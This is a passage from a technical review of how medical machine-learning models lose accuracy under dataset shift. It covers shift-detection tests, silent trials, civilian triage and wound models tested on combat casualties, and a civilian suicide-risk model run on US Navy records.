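| MMD with a learned similarity score | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Comparison of model outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M (disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier was the best test on heart records, but on the photographs it raised the alarm less often than the permitted false-alarm rate. Detectron and D3M were more consistent across datasets. Both look for alternative versions of the model that fit the source data about as well as the original, then count how often these disagree with it on target records. Frequent disagreement suggests that the source data don't determine the right answer for the new patients. D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues developed, does not need the training data once the model is in use, but its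 detection rate on heart records varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. With only 10 records, none of the eight tests detected the shift more than 40% of the time on the heart records or photographs.

False alarms matter too, because staff stop responding to a monitor that goes off constantly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among hospital patients on data from before 2018, then ran it on data from later half-years. The model's accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other tests. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the data it was run on, accuracy fell and all the tests detected it.

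### Harmless shifts and undetected harm

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest example of a harmless shift. It tests a model that compares a tissue image with two sentences, one describing a tumor and the other normal tissue, and picks the closer match. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same scanner, and the target images came from two hospitals with other scanners. By MMD, both target hospitals were about 25 times as far from the reference as ordinary batches of reference images were. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one target hospital and rose slightly at the other. By Mahalanobis distance, the hospital where AUROC rose was about twice as far from the reference as the one where it fell.

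A shift does no harm if the model doesn't use the inputs that changed, or if the new patients are no harder to classify than the old ones. For example, a triage model that uses only pulse and blood pressure can still work in a mostly male population, as long as those readings imply the same risk in men and women. Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than its p-value. With 135,282 civilian and 5,956 military records, a gap of 1.3 percentage points in a characteristic that about half the patients have would be statistically significant.

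A harmful shift can also go undetected, most often because there are too few records or because the change affects a small group. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the images, their best method, given 200 images, detected the shift 28% of the time. A test may also leave out the input that changed, and no test of inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a system that classifies detected shifts as prevalence shift, covariate shift or both, to help with choosing a remedy. The system has no category for concept shift, so a hospital would have to rule that out by other means.

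### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods also estimate the model's accuracy on the target population from unlabelled records. Each relies on its own assumption to compensate for the missing outcomes.

| Method | How it works | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Reweights source patients to match the target and measures the model's error on them | Covariate shift only, and the source covers every kind of target patient |
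| Average confidence | Averages the model's own probability that each answer is right | The model's confidence is as well calibrated in the target as in the source |
| Optimal transport | Pairs target records with nearby source records and borrows their outcomes | The shift changed the recorded inputs but not the outcomes |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. The model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. In one scenario the customers really became less active, and in another a simulated database fault recorded half of them as inactive when they weren't. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1.

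| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate in the scenario that fitted its assumption and worse than doing nothing in the other. When both changes happened together, assuming that the score had stayed the same was more accurate than either method. A field hospital with unusually low blood pressure readings would face the same problem, because staff couldn't tell from the readings alone whether patients were bleeding more or the cuffs were reading low.

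Average confidence, the simplest of the three methods, uses a model's mean confidence to estimate its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the raw estimate tends to be too high. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on held-out source data.

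Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that a single constant works badly when one class is rare. Models then often mistake rare cases for common ones but seldom the reverse, so they are overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Accuracy is also a poor target for the estimate, since a model that never flags anyone is 99% accurate when 1% of patients need urgent care. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate constant for each class, so it can also estimate sensitivity. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining structures in images. They focused mainly on differences in how images were acquired, which usually don't change the correct answer.

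Guan and Zhou used a model's confidence as a warning signal. Their index is 0 when every prediction is 50% and 1 when every prediction is 0% or 100%. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model failed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the one where it worked. This is encouraging, but the 20 overlapping batches from each hospital are still evidence from only two hospitals. A model can also be confident when it is wrong, and a language model that takes an "expectant" casualty to be pregnant may be no less confident than usual.

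### Predicting the drop at other hospitals

Once a model has been tested at several hospitals, researchers can check whether the distance between the hospitals' data predicts how much accuracy the model loses. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested this across six US health systems in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*. They trained a model on data from 153,821 hospital stays in one system to predict moderate or severe kidney injury within 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.81 on later patients from the same system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other five. Retraining on local data often helped. At one site, the AUROC for predicting kidney injury of any severity was 0.71 with the imported model and 0.83 with the retrained one.

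To measure the distance between sites, Song and colleagues calculated MMD separately for each input and gave more weight to the inputs that mattered most to the model. They also added a heavy penalty for missing inputs. The penalty was important because the model's second most important input was a code for the antibiotic vancomycin that none of the other five sites used. The sites recorded the same drug at different levels of detail.

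With only the most important input, the correlation between this distance and the drop in AUROC was 0.15. With the top 13 inputs it was 0.95, and the best-fitting line was:

Drop in AUROC = 0.344 × distance − 0.018

A site at a distance of 0.3 should therefore see a drop of about 0.085, from 0.81 to 0.72.

The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it appears. The line was fitted to only five sites, and Song and colleagues chose 13 inputs because that number gave the best fit to those same sites. Even without that choice, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 among five points runs from about 0.42 to almost 1. The relationship is probably real, because the correlation was above 0.9 in 16 of 18 cases when they repeated the analysis with each site as the source and with three kinds of model. But the slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.44. At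 a distance of 0.3, the drop could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.12, so the model could be usable or poor.

The method also depends on the new site resembling those that produced the line. All six were civilian health systems in the central United States that stored their records in a common format, and a field hospital would be far outside that range. Input distances also don't measure some of the differences among the six sites. For example, patients with higher hemoglobin had a higher risk of kidney injury at one site and a lower risk at another.

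### How many local outcomes are enough

A sample of local patients with known outcomes measures accuracy directly. The number needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a sensitivity of p and a margin of error m, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

Patients with the outcome = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 patients. Only patients who had the outcome count towards sensitivity, so the total number of records needed depends on prevalence. If 1% of patients have the outcome, the hospital needs about 13,900 records. The invented field hospital, where 40% of casualties are urgent, needs about 350.

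A hospital can rule out a complete failure with a much smaller sample. Suppose it tests the model on 20 patients who had the outcome and accepts the model if it flags at least 16 of them. A model with 90% sensitivity passes about 96% of the time, while one with 50% sensitivity passes less than 1% of the time. At 1% prevalence, finding 20 such patients takes about 2,000 records.

These calculations assume that the patients with known outcomes are representative, and often they aren't. Clinicians order blood tests for patients they are worried about, so other patients have no results. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined this problem in American intensive care records, using outcomes such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. It found that when hospitals differ and test results are also missing, correcting for only one of these problems can misrepresent how well a model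 would do at a new hospital. The safest solution is to establish the outcome for a random sample of all patients.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on data from current patients in the place where it will be used, but clinicians don't see its predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. This tests the whole system, including the local equipment and software. It also avoids a problem with testing a model already in use, which is that clinicians may act on a correct warning and prevent the outcome, making the warning look like a false alarm.

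Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that a silent trial exposed a failure the original test had missed. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 in a silent trial in late 2020, when it flagged every kidney as blocked.

The team found that the new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and that the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new data added, and it scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

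A two-sample test would have confirmed the difference in age, but that difference was mostly irrelevant. The first trial included 136 images of blocked kidneys, close to the 139 cases in the calculation above, but they came from only 45 patients. Repeat scans of the same child are similar, so the trial was less precise than one with 136 separate patients would have been. If each child counted only once, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% would be about 9 points instead of 5.

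Silent trials are still uncommon. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. There were no formal guidelines for running them, and few of the papers reported checking the model's outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients. An international group called Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Finding patients is the harder problem in combat medicine, because a silent trial needs a steady flow of them and military hospitals see few combat casualties in peacetime. Researchers usually have to test models on old registry records instead.

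### External validation is rare

Most medical models are never tested on outside patients, even retrospectively. *Artificial intelligence in orthopedic trauma surgery* (Wurm, Ertel and Laue, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of AI for fractures and other injuries to bones and joints. Only 22, or 15%, included external validation, and two tested a model prospectively. The 15% is approximate because one person screened the studies and the search relied on an AI research tool's ranking of the results. It may also be too high, because the review counted a test on any separate public dataset as external validation, whether or not the patients resembled those the model was meant for.

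Prospective testing is also rare among products on the market. A study reported in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) linked 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorized in the United States to a registered prospective trial.

Internal tests are a poor substitute for external validation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, cite a model for predicting deaths from injury that had an AUROC of 0.9974 in data on 6.5 million patients but no independent external validation. They argue that scores this high in trauma patients often indicate flaws in the study. When researchers tested trauma models elsewhere, the loss of performance varied widely. One model for predicting deaths before patients reached hospital lost only about 3% across several countries, while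 others lost more in distant populations.

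## Civilian triage and wound models tested on combat casualties

Xu and colleagues developed a triage model to help ambulance crews at major incidents, such as bombings, quickly find the patients who need lifesaving treatment. They trained it on civilian trauma registry data from England and Wales, where most of the patients had fallen from less than two meters. They then tested it on thousands of combat casualties from Britain's military trauma registry. These casualties were treated at British military hospitals, mostly in Iraq and Afghanistan, and their wounds are closer to those of a terrorist attack.

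### The civilian model

A patient counted as urgent if the records met at least one of eight criteria, such as surgery to stop bleeding in the torso within four hours of reaching hospital, or a chest tube within two. Of the 193,261 civilian patients with usable records, 11.3% were urgent. Xu and colleagues trained their models on the earliest 135,282 patients and kept the latest 57,979 for testing. They tried four types of model on combinations of three to seven of the 13 possible inputs, because a responder at the scene has time for only a few questions.

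The team chose two models. The simpler one is a decision tree with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient is breathing unaided, can obey commands and has a chest injury. A responder could follow it on a printed card. On the later civilians, it had a sensitivity of 73.0% and an AUROC of 0.782. The other model, which needs a phone or similar device, is gradient-boosted, meaning that it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its four variables are breathing, chest injury, a graded score for movement and whether the injury is blunt or penetrating. The team could test only this model on the military casualties, who were a very different group.

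| | Civilians, training | Civilians, later | Military casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 135,282 | 57,979 | 5,956 |
| Median age | 64 | 71 | 24 |
| Aged 65 or over | 48.8% | 57.3% | 0.4% |
| Male | 53.8% | 50.9% | 97.9% |
| Blunt injury | 97.0% | 97.4% | 18.3% |
| Fall from under 2 m | 56.3% | 62.7% | 1.3% |
| Gunshot | 0.2% | 0.2% | 38.9% |
| Blast | 0.07% | 0.09% | 49.1% |
| Died | 5.7% | 6.2% | 4.6% |

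The model doesn't use age or sex, so those differences could affect it only indirectly. Leaving out age was fortunate. In the civilian data, being over 65 predicted lower urgency, probably because so many of the older patients had minor falls, and Xu and colleagues warn that such patients are a poor guide to older people hurt in a bombing. The model also treats all penetrating wounds alike, whether from a knife, bullet or bomb, so it didn't depend on the few civilians with blast injuries.

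"Military casualties" is also a loose description. *Major Incident triage* used the same military registry and describes it as covering British and coalition troops, detainees and local civilians.

### Why sensitivity rose while AUROC fell

| Four-variable model | Later civilians | Military casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.9% | 97.6% |
| Overtriage | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| AUROC | 0.817 | 0.778 |

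The model missed far fewer urgent patients on the battlefield and a smaller share of its alarms were false, but it was worse at ranking patients by urgency. These results are compatible because sensitivity and overtriage depend on the threshold for classifying a patient as urgent, while the AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds.

Penetrating injury was an important sign of urgency in the civilian data, so it raises a patient's score. It was present in 3% of civilians and 82% of military casualties. If the score threshold for urgency was unchanged, many more casualties would have exceeded it, both urgent and non-urgent, which would raise sensitivity. But a feature that most casualties share does little to distinguish urgent cases from non-urgent ones, which probably explains most of the fall in AUROC.

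Overtriage is harder to interpret because it also depends on prevalence. If p is the share of casualties who are urgent, then among all casualties the true alarms are sensitivity × p and the false alarms are (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). The ratio of false to true alarms is overtriage / (1 − overtriage), so:

1 − specificity = sensitivity × [overtriage / (1 − overtriage)] × [p / (1 − p)]

For the military casualties, this comes to 0.976 × (0.575 / 0.425) × p / (1 − p), or 1.32 × p / (1 − p).

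The main paper doesn't report p for the military casualties, but its other results limit the range. The left-hand side can't exceed 1, so p can't be above 43%. Nor can p be much below 13%, because the specificity would then be about 80% or more, which with a sensitivity of 97.6% would put the AUROC above the reported 0.778.

| Share of casualties who are urgent | Specificity | Share of all casualties flagged |
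|---|---|---|
| 15% | 77% | 34% |
| 20% | 67% | 46% |
| 30% | 43% | 69% |
| 40% | 12% | 92% |

So the published results fit anything from a good triage tool to one that flags almost everybody. Another study of the same two registries, *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool* (Vassallo, Smith and Wallis, 2017), helps narrow the range. It used a different list of lifesaving treatments and found that 47.6% of military casualties and 19.5% of civilians were urgent. If the definition used by Xu and colleagues is stricter to the same degree in both groups, about 30% of military casualties would be urgent under it. This is a rough estimate. The military registry doesn't record when treatments were given, so Vassallo's team assumed that everything done at a deployed hospital happened within four hours, which may have put some less urgent casualties in the urgent group.

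Assuming 30% of casualties are urgent, the model would flag 293 of the 300 urgent casualties in every 1,000, along with 396 of the 700 others. Among 1,000 of the later civilians, it flagged about 75 of the 96 urgent patients and 243 of the 904 others. The chance that a non-urgent patient would be flagged rose from 27% to 57%, even though overtriage fell. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their civilian levels, the higher prevalence would have lowered overtriage to about 45%. It fell only to 57.5% because the model flagged many more people.

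The training method may also have suited combat casualties better than civilians. Urgent civilians were rare, so Xu and colleagues balanced the training data by leaving out non-urgent patients at random. If this made half the training patients urgent, then by the odds correction for prior shift, a raw prediction of 50% would mean a risk of about 10% among the later civilians and 30% among the casualties. The model would overestimate the risk in both populations, but by less among the casualties.

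### The army's own triage rule

The British military already had a seven-step triage flow chart, the Battlefield Casualty Drills (BCD) Triage Sieve. *The BCD Triage Sieve outperforms all existing major incident triage tools* (Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues, 2021) had found it the most sensitive of ten such tools on civilian patients. Xu and colleagues compared the sieve with their model on the 5,455 military casualties whose records held enough information for both.

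| | Later civilians | Military casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Army rule: sensitivity | 68.2% | 80.2% |
| Army rule: overtriage | 80.8% | 47.4% |
| Model: sensitivity | 77.9% | 97.3% |
| Model: overtriage | 76.4% | 58.5% |

The army's rule is a useful control because it wasn't fitted to the civilian registry. Its sensitivity was still 12 points higher, and its overtriage 33 points lower, in combat casualties than in civilians. Some of the model's apparent improvement must therefore come from differences in the patients or the records.

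The model did better than the rule on both measures in civilians, but in casualties it found more urgent patients and also raised more false alarms. For every 100 urgent casualties, the model found 97 and wrongly flagged 137 others, while the rule found 80 and wrongly flagged 72. These figures don't depend on the unknown prevalence. The model raised nearly four additional false alarms for each additional urgent casualty it found.

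Flagging some of the remaining patients at random would raise any rule's sensitivity, so the model should at least do better than that. To match the model's 97.3% sensitivity this way, the army's rule would have to flag 86% of the casualties it now passes over. If 30% of casualties are urgent, this would wrongly flag about 91% of the non-urgent ones, compared with 59% for the model, so the model is clearly adding information. If slightly more than 40% are urgent, random flagging would do just as well. Knowing the share of military casualties who were urgent would settle this, and any report of a triage test should give that share alongside the sensitivity.

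Even if the model is better than chance, a commander may not want to use it. Flagging seven casualties in ten gives a surgeon with two operating tables little help in deciding whom to treat first. Xu and colleagues note that no British or international guidance defines acceptable error rates for major incidents. Raising the threshold would flag fewer casualties, but there are few thresholds to choose from. In the military records, the movement score was either normal or missing and the other three inputs have two values each, so the model could give casualties at most 16 different scores.

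### Missing coma scores

The missing movement scores are also why the simpler tool remains untested. The Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard measure of consciousness, gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A 6 for movement means the patient obeys commands, and whether the patient does so is one of the simpler tool's three questions. The military registry doesn't routinely record the three scores separately. Xu and colleagues could fill in a 6 for patients with a total of 15, which requires full marks on all three parts. But a total of 14 could include a movement score of either 5 or 6, and lower totals are more ambiguous. This left 2,046 casualties, or 34.3%, without a movement score.

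Their decision tree couldn't make a prediction when an answer was missing. Leaving those casualties out would not have helped, because everyone who remained had a 6, so one of the three questions would have had the same answer for the whole group. The test would also have excluded the patients with impaired consciousness, many of whom need treatment most. *Determining the optimal method of triage for the UK major incident setting* (Malik, 2024) still lists a military test of the simple tool as future work.

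The four-variable model did produce a score for these casualties. Gradient-boosted trees send a missing value down a default branch, which is normally learned from training patients with the same value missing. Xu and colleagues had excluded civilians with missing inputs, so the default branch used for a third of the casualties was not learned from data. If it happened to lead towards "urgent", the missing value had the same effect on the score as impaired consciousness, and part of the 97.6% sensitivity was luck. Separate results for casualties with a total of 15 would show how large this effect was.

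The most influential input, whether the patient was breathing unaided, has a further problem. The civilian registry doesn't record it, so the team assumed that patients who had received an advanced airway procedure or other airway support at the scene were not breathing unaided. An advanced airway procedure before hospital is also one of the eight criteria for being urgent, so the input contains part of what the model is meant to predict, which probably inflates its results. Data on chest injuries also came from hospital records, including scans and operations that a responder at the scene would not have. A prospective test in which medics enter what they can see would probably give lower figures for both civilians and soldiers.

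### Moving a military rule to civilians

Results from testing a military triage rule on civilians support the explanation based on prevalence. *Major Incident triage* describes how researchers derived the rule from 3,654 casualties at Camp Bastion, the British base in Afghanistan. The rule flags anyone with a coma score below 14, a heart rate above 100, or a breathing rate that is too low or too high. Vassallo and colleagues report its results on those casualties and on 127,233 patients from the civilian registry.

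| | Military casualties | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 47.6% | 19.5% |
| Sensitivity | 69.9% | 57.8% |
| Specificity | 65.3% | 71.5% |
| Overtriage | 35.2% | 67.1% |

Sensitivity fell and overtriage rose, the opposite of the British civilian model's result. Here the prevalence is known, so we can work out why overtriage rose. Keeping the military sensitivity and specificity and changing only the prevalence to 19.5% gives an overtriage of 67.2%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The rule's alarms were therefore much less reliable among civilians mainly because a smaller proportion of civilians were urgent cases.

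The fall in sensitivity needs another explanation. Pulse, breathing and consciousness seem to have been weaker signs of urgency in the civilian patients, who had a median age of 61 and very different injuries. The list of lifesaving treatments may also have contributed. The most frequent one among the casualties was a tourniquet, which is common for a leg injured by a mine but rare for a broken hip.

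*Major Incident triage* warns that the registry left out people with minor or no injuries, which affects every figure drawn from it. The tests therefore lack the patients who are easiest to classify as non-urgent. Many people at a real bombing can walk away, so prevalence would be lower there than in the registry, and specificity might be higher.

Triage rules have still moved between the two populations. The National Health Service's current tool for major incidents is a civilian adaptation of the army's Triage Sieve. The researchers tested the rule on civilian patients and found it more sensitive than the civilian tool then in use, and Malik credits this comparison with bringing about the change.

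### How much models lose between ordinary hospitals

A fall in AUROC from 0.817 to 0.778 is not necessarily an effect of combat, because civilian models lose as much when they are used in another country. Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, trained a model on 47,357 injured adults in Sweden and tested it on 29,709 in Norway. The model uses 13 kinds of information available at the scene to predict whether a patient has severe injuries, defined as a standard injury score above 15. The two countries have similar patients and geography, and their registries follow the same international template.

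The AUROC was 0.88 in Sweden and 0.83 in Norway. Severe injuries were more common in the Norwegian data (25.2% compared with 16.9%), partly because the registries have different entry rules. The model's predictions were also too extreme in Norway, slightly underestimating risk for patients with a low predicted risk and overestimating it for those with a high predicted risk. Bakidou and colleagues consider the calibration acceptable but say the model could need recalibration.

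They also report that the model could cut the share of severely injured patients sent to the wrong kind of hospital from 56% to 5%. That 5% isn't a prediction of how the model would do on arrival in a new country, because they used the Norwegian outcomes to pick the threshold that produced it. At that threshold, 66% of the patients flagged did not have severe injuries. (The paper's own overtriage figure of 61% is the share of patients without severe injuries who were flagged, so it isn't comparable with the British figures.)

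Bakidou and colleagues report that a Dutch model had an AUROC of 0.75 on English patients, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 in earlier tests. The English patients had about 2.5 times as many severe injuries as the model predicted. Recalibration fully corrected the predicted total but left the AUROC at 0.75.

These comparisons are rough, since the models predict different things and AUROC depends on how varied the patients are. The British model may also have been less affected by the move to combat because it has only four inputs, which mean roughly the same thing in Birmingham and Helmand. Still, a drop of 0.04 in AUROC is within the normal range for a trauma model used in a new place. The move to combat changed what an alarm means more than it changed the AUROC.

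### American casualties

American records also suggest that simple physiological measures remain useful in combat. *An assessment of clinical accuracy of vital sign based triage* applied seven existing scores to 12,268 casualties from the Defense Department's registry. The scores' performance depended on the outcome being predicted. Within the first 24 hours, the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, had an AUROC of 0.89 for predicting a transfusion of at least three units but only 0.72 for predicting death. START, a triage flow chart from American civilian practice, had an AUROC of 0.82 for transfusion and 0.89 for death. A military hospital planning its blood supply might therefore reasonably choose a different score from a medic identifying casualties likely to die. The estimates for death are less certain because only 168 casualties died within 24 hours.

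A newer system, Field AI Triage, is meant to predict the need for blood and surgery from vital signs, visible injuries and a medic's spoken description. *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams* (2026) covers 391 patients whom American special operations surgeons treated in 37 mass-casualty events. About half had blast injuries. Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues conclude that the algorithm predicts the need for both blood and surgery from data available immediately in combat.

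Lagazzi and colleagues both fitted and tested their model on combat casualties, although the paper's title suggests a test of a finished civilian model. They used five-fold cross-validation: they divided the 391 patients into five groups, fitted a logistic regression to four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. This can show that the chosen inputs carry information in combat, but not that a model fitted to civilians would work there. Also, only 31 patients received more than four units of blood, or about six in each test group.

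The study does reveal a concept shift. Special operations surgeons often open the abdomen to find out what is wrong, where a civilian surgeon would usually have a scanner. Lagazzi and colleagues list this practice as a possible source of error. A model trained on civilian data to predict when surgeons open an abdomen would be wrong about many of these patients, even if it assessed their injuries perfectly. The British definition of urgency has the same weakness, because it counts the treatments patients received, and those depend on the hospital as well as the wound.

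### Outlining wounds in photographs

The best transfer result in this group is for tracing the edge of a wound in a photograph, a first step towards measuring wounds automatically. This task involves no prediction of treatment or survival. In *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Framework Achieves Generalizable Military Wound Segmentation*, Thompson, Lisboa and colleagues trained models on 599 images from 101 patients at an American civilian trauma center. They tested the models on 116 images from 21 other patients at that center and on 100 images of wounded arms and legs from 27 military patients at a separate institution.

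The method has two stages. A small model draws a box around the wound, and a larger one, SAM 2.1, traces the wound's edge inside the box. SAM 2.1 had already been trained to outline objects using millions of everyday images, and the team adapted it to wounds by training only 0.4% of its parameters. They tried two small models, EfficientNet-B0 and FastViT-T8, with and without the second stage. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

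| Method | Civilian wounds | Military wounds |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 alone | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with SAM 2.1 | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| FastViT-T8 alone | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| FastViT-T8 with SAM 2.1 | 0.965 | 0.962 |

All four methods' scores fell by less than 0.01. The small models did nearly as well without the second stage, although Thompson and colleagues attribute the success to the two-stage design. The second stage helped mainly by correcting a few bad outlines. With FastViT-T8, it improved the outlines on 24% of the military images and worsened them on 8%, and in one case it raised the score from 0.573 to 0.961. With EfficientNet-B0, which had fewer bad outlines to correct, the improvement could have been due to chance.

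Outlining probably transfers well because the image contains everything needed to draw the correct outline. A blast wound may look unlike anything in the training images, but the correct outline is still the edge of the damaged skin, and a person could trace it without knowing who the patient was or which hospital took the photograph. The change from civilian to combat wounds is therefore close to a pure covariate shift. Prevalence doesn't matter either, because every image shows a wound. The small training set was also less of a limitation than it appears, because SAM 2.1 had already been trained on many other kinds of edge. In triage, by contrast, whether a casualty needs surgery within four hours depends on internal damage, the delay before reaching hospital and the surgeon's habits, none of which were among the triage model's four variables.

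The military sample is enough to rule out a general collapse in performance. The 95% confidence interval for the two-stage methods on military wounds runs from 0.950 to 0.970. Thompson and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole patients, which allows for the similarity between photographs of the same person. But 27 patients can't represent every kind of combat wound. A type that occurs in one patient in twenty would be missing from about a quarter of samples that size. Burns and wounds to the face or trunk could also be harder, and the test covered only arms and legs. A high average can also obscure serious failures. Used alone, FastViT-T8 averaged 0.947 on the military images, even though it scored 0.573 on one of them. Before medics rely on such a tool, someone should test it on photographs taken in the field, with dirt, dressings and poor light, and report the worst outlines along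 with the average.

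## A civilian suicide-risk model tested in the US Navy

Suicide is harder to predict than the need for surgery, because it is rare and people often hide their intentions. Ripperger and colleagues took a model built from the records of civilian patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and ran it on eleven years of US Navy records. They then retrained it, recalibrated it and added military information, and compared these corrections in the same population.

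### The Vanderbilt model

Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) developed the model using the records of 5,543 adults with a code for self-injury. Two experts read the charts and confirmed that 3,250 of the patients had made a nonfatal suicide attempt. Vanderbilt later added to its records system a version trained to distinguish these 3,250 patients from 12,695 others with no recorded attempts.

The model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. The predicted risk is the share of trees that predict an attempt. The model requires no patient interview because hospitals already store its inputs: age, sex, race, diagnoses, types of medication and the number of visits in each of the past five years.

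*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a silent trial on 77,973 patients at Vanderbilt, the model's home institution. The Navy results can be compared with the results of this trial.

### Ranking patients in the Navy

The Navy data covered 260,583 active-duty members who used the Naval Medical Center Portsmouth in Virginia or its clinics between 2007 and 2017. For each of 6,476,555 visits, the model received only the information available at that point. Ripperger and colleagues then checked whether a code for suicidal behavior appeared on the same day or within 30 days, which happened for 16,715 visits, or 0.26%.

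| Test | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, suicidal thoughts | 0.836 | 0.009 |
| Vanderbilt, suicide attempts | 0.797 | 0.001 |
| Navy, whole system | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Navy, branch clinics only | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The Navy paper gives 0.836 as the home result, which implies a loss of about 0.11. But that figure is for predicting suicidal thoughts. The Navy outcome used the self-injury codes from the model's development, so 0.797 is the closer comparison and the loss is about 0.07. (The news release Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study validates use of VUMC suicide risk model in Navy primary care* (2023) describes the Navy outcome as thoughts or attempts, in which case neither comparison is exact.)

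The care setting differed as well as the population. The Vanderbilt trial covered hospital stays, emergency visits and day surgery, while 92% of the Navy visits were outpatient. Within Vanderbilt, the model's AUROC for suicide attempts was 0.84 in the adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54 in psychiatric care, so its performance in the Navy was not unusually poor by comparison.

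### Why the predicted risks were far too high

The Vanderbilt model's calibration was much worse than its ranking. A model that predicted a risk of 0.26% at every visit would have a Brier score of about 0.0026 (0.0026 × 0.9974). The Vanderbilt model's score in the Navy was 0.10, nearly 40 times as high.

The Brier score also gives a range for the average predicted risk. Almost no visits preceded suicidal behavior, so the squared error at a typical visit is the square of the predicted risk. These squares averaged about 0.10. The average predicted risk would be 32% if every visit had the same prediction, and 10% if a tenth of visits had a prediction of 100% and the rest had zero. The model's average must lie between these two values, which are about 40 and 120 times the true frequency.

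Much of this error probably comes from the high share of suicide attempts in the training data rather than from anything particular to sailors. Because attempts are so rare, the developers raised the share of cases among the training patients to 20%. After the odds correction for prior shift, a prediction of 20% corresponds to a risk of 0.26% in the Navy, and a prediction of 50% to about 1%. The same predictions would correspond to even lower risks at Vanderbilt, where only about 0.1% of visits preceded an attempt. So if the outcome's frequency were the only difference between the two settings, the raw predictions would have been further off at Vanderbilt than in the Navy.

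Walsh and colleagues expected this problem and found that the model was poorly calibrated at Vanderbilt. They used outcomes from the first five months of the trial to fit a logistic regression that adjusted the model's predictions. In the next five months, a statistical test no longer detected miscalibration.

But the training mix may not explain the whole error. Most of the predictions published for Vanderbilt were below 2%, far lower than the Navy average. The Vanderbilt figures may already include a correction, or something in the Navy records may have raised the scores. The Navy's records are unusually complete, covering pharmacies, outside clinics and care in war zones, so a sailor may have more visits and prescriptions on file than an equally healthy civilian, and the model would count them. Running the uncorrected model on both sets of records would show how much of the error came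 from the new population.

### Retraining, recalibration and military variables

Ripperger and colleagues tested their corrections on 2.4 million visits to the Navy's outpatient clinics. They retrained the model by building a new one of the same kind, with the same inputs, from Navy records. They then recalibrated the retrained model and, separately, added 318 inputs, including rank, time in service, marital status, education, aptitude-test category and codes for brain injury.

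The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and kept all of a person's visits in the same fold, so the model was never tested on anyone in its training data. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Random ranking would score about 0.0006, the share of visits that preceded suicidal behavior.

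| Model | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for every visit | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 0.00060 |
| Civilian model, branch clinics | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
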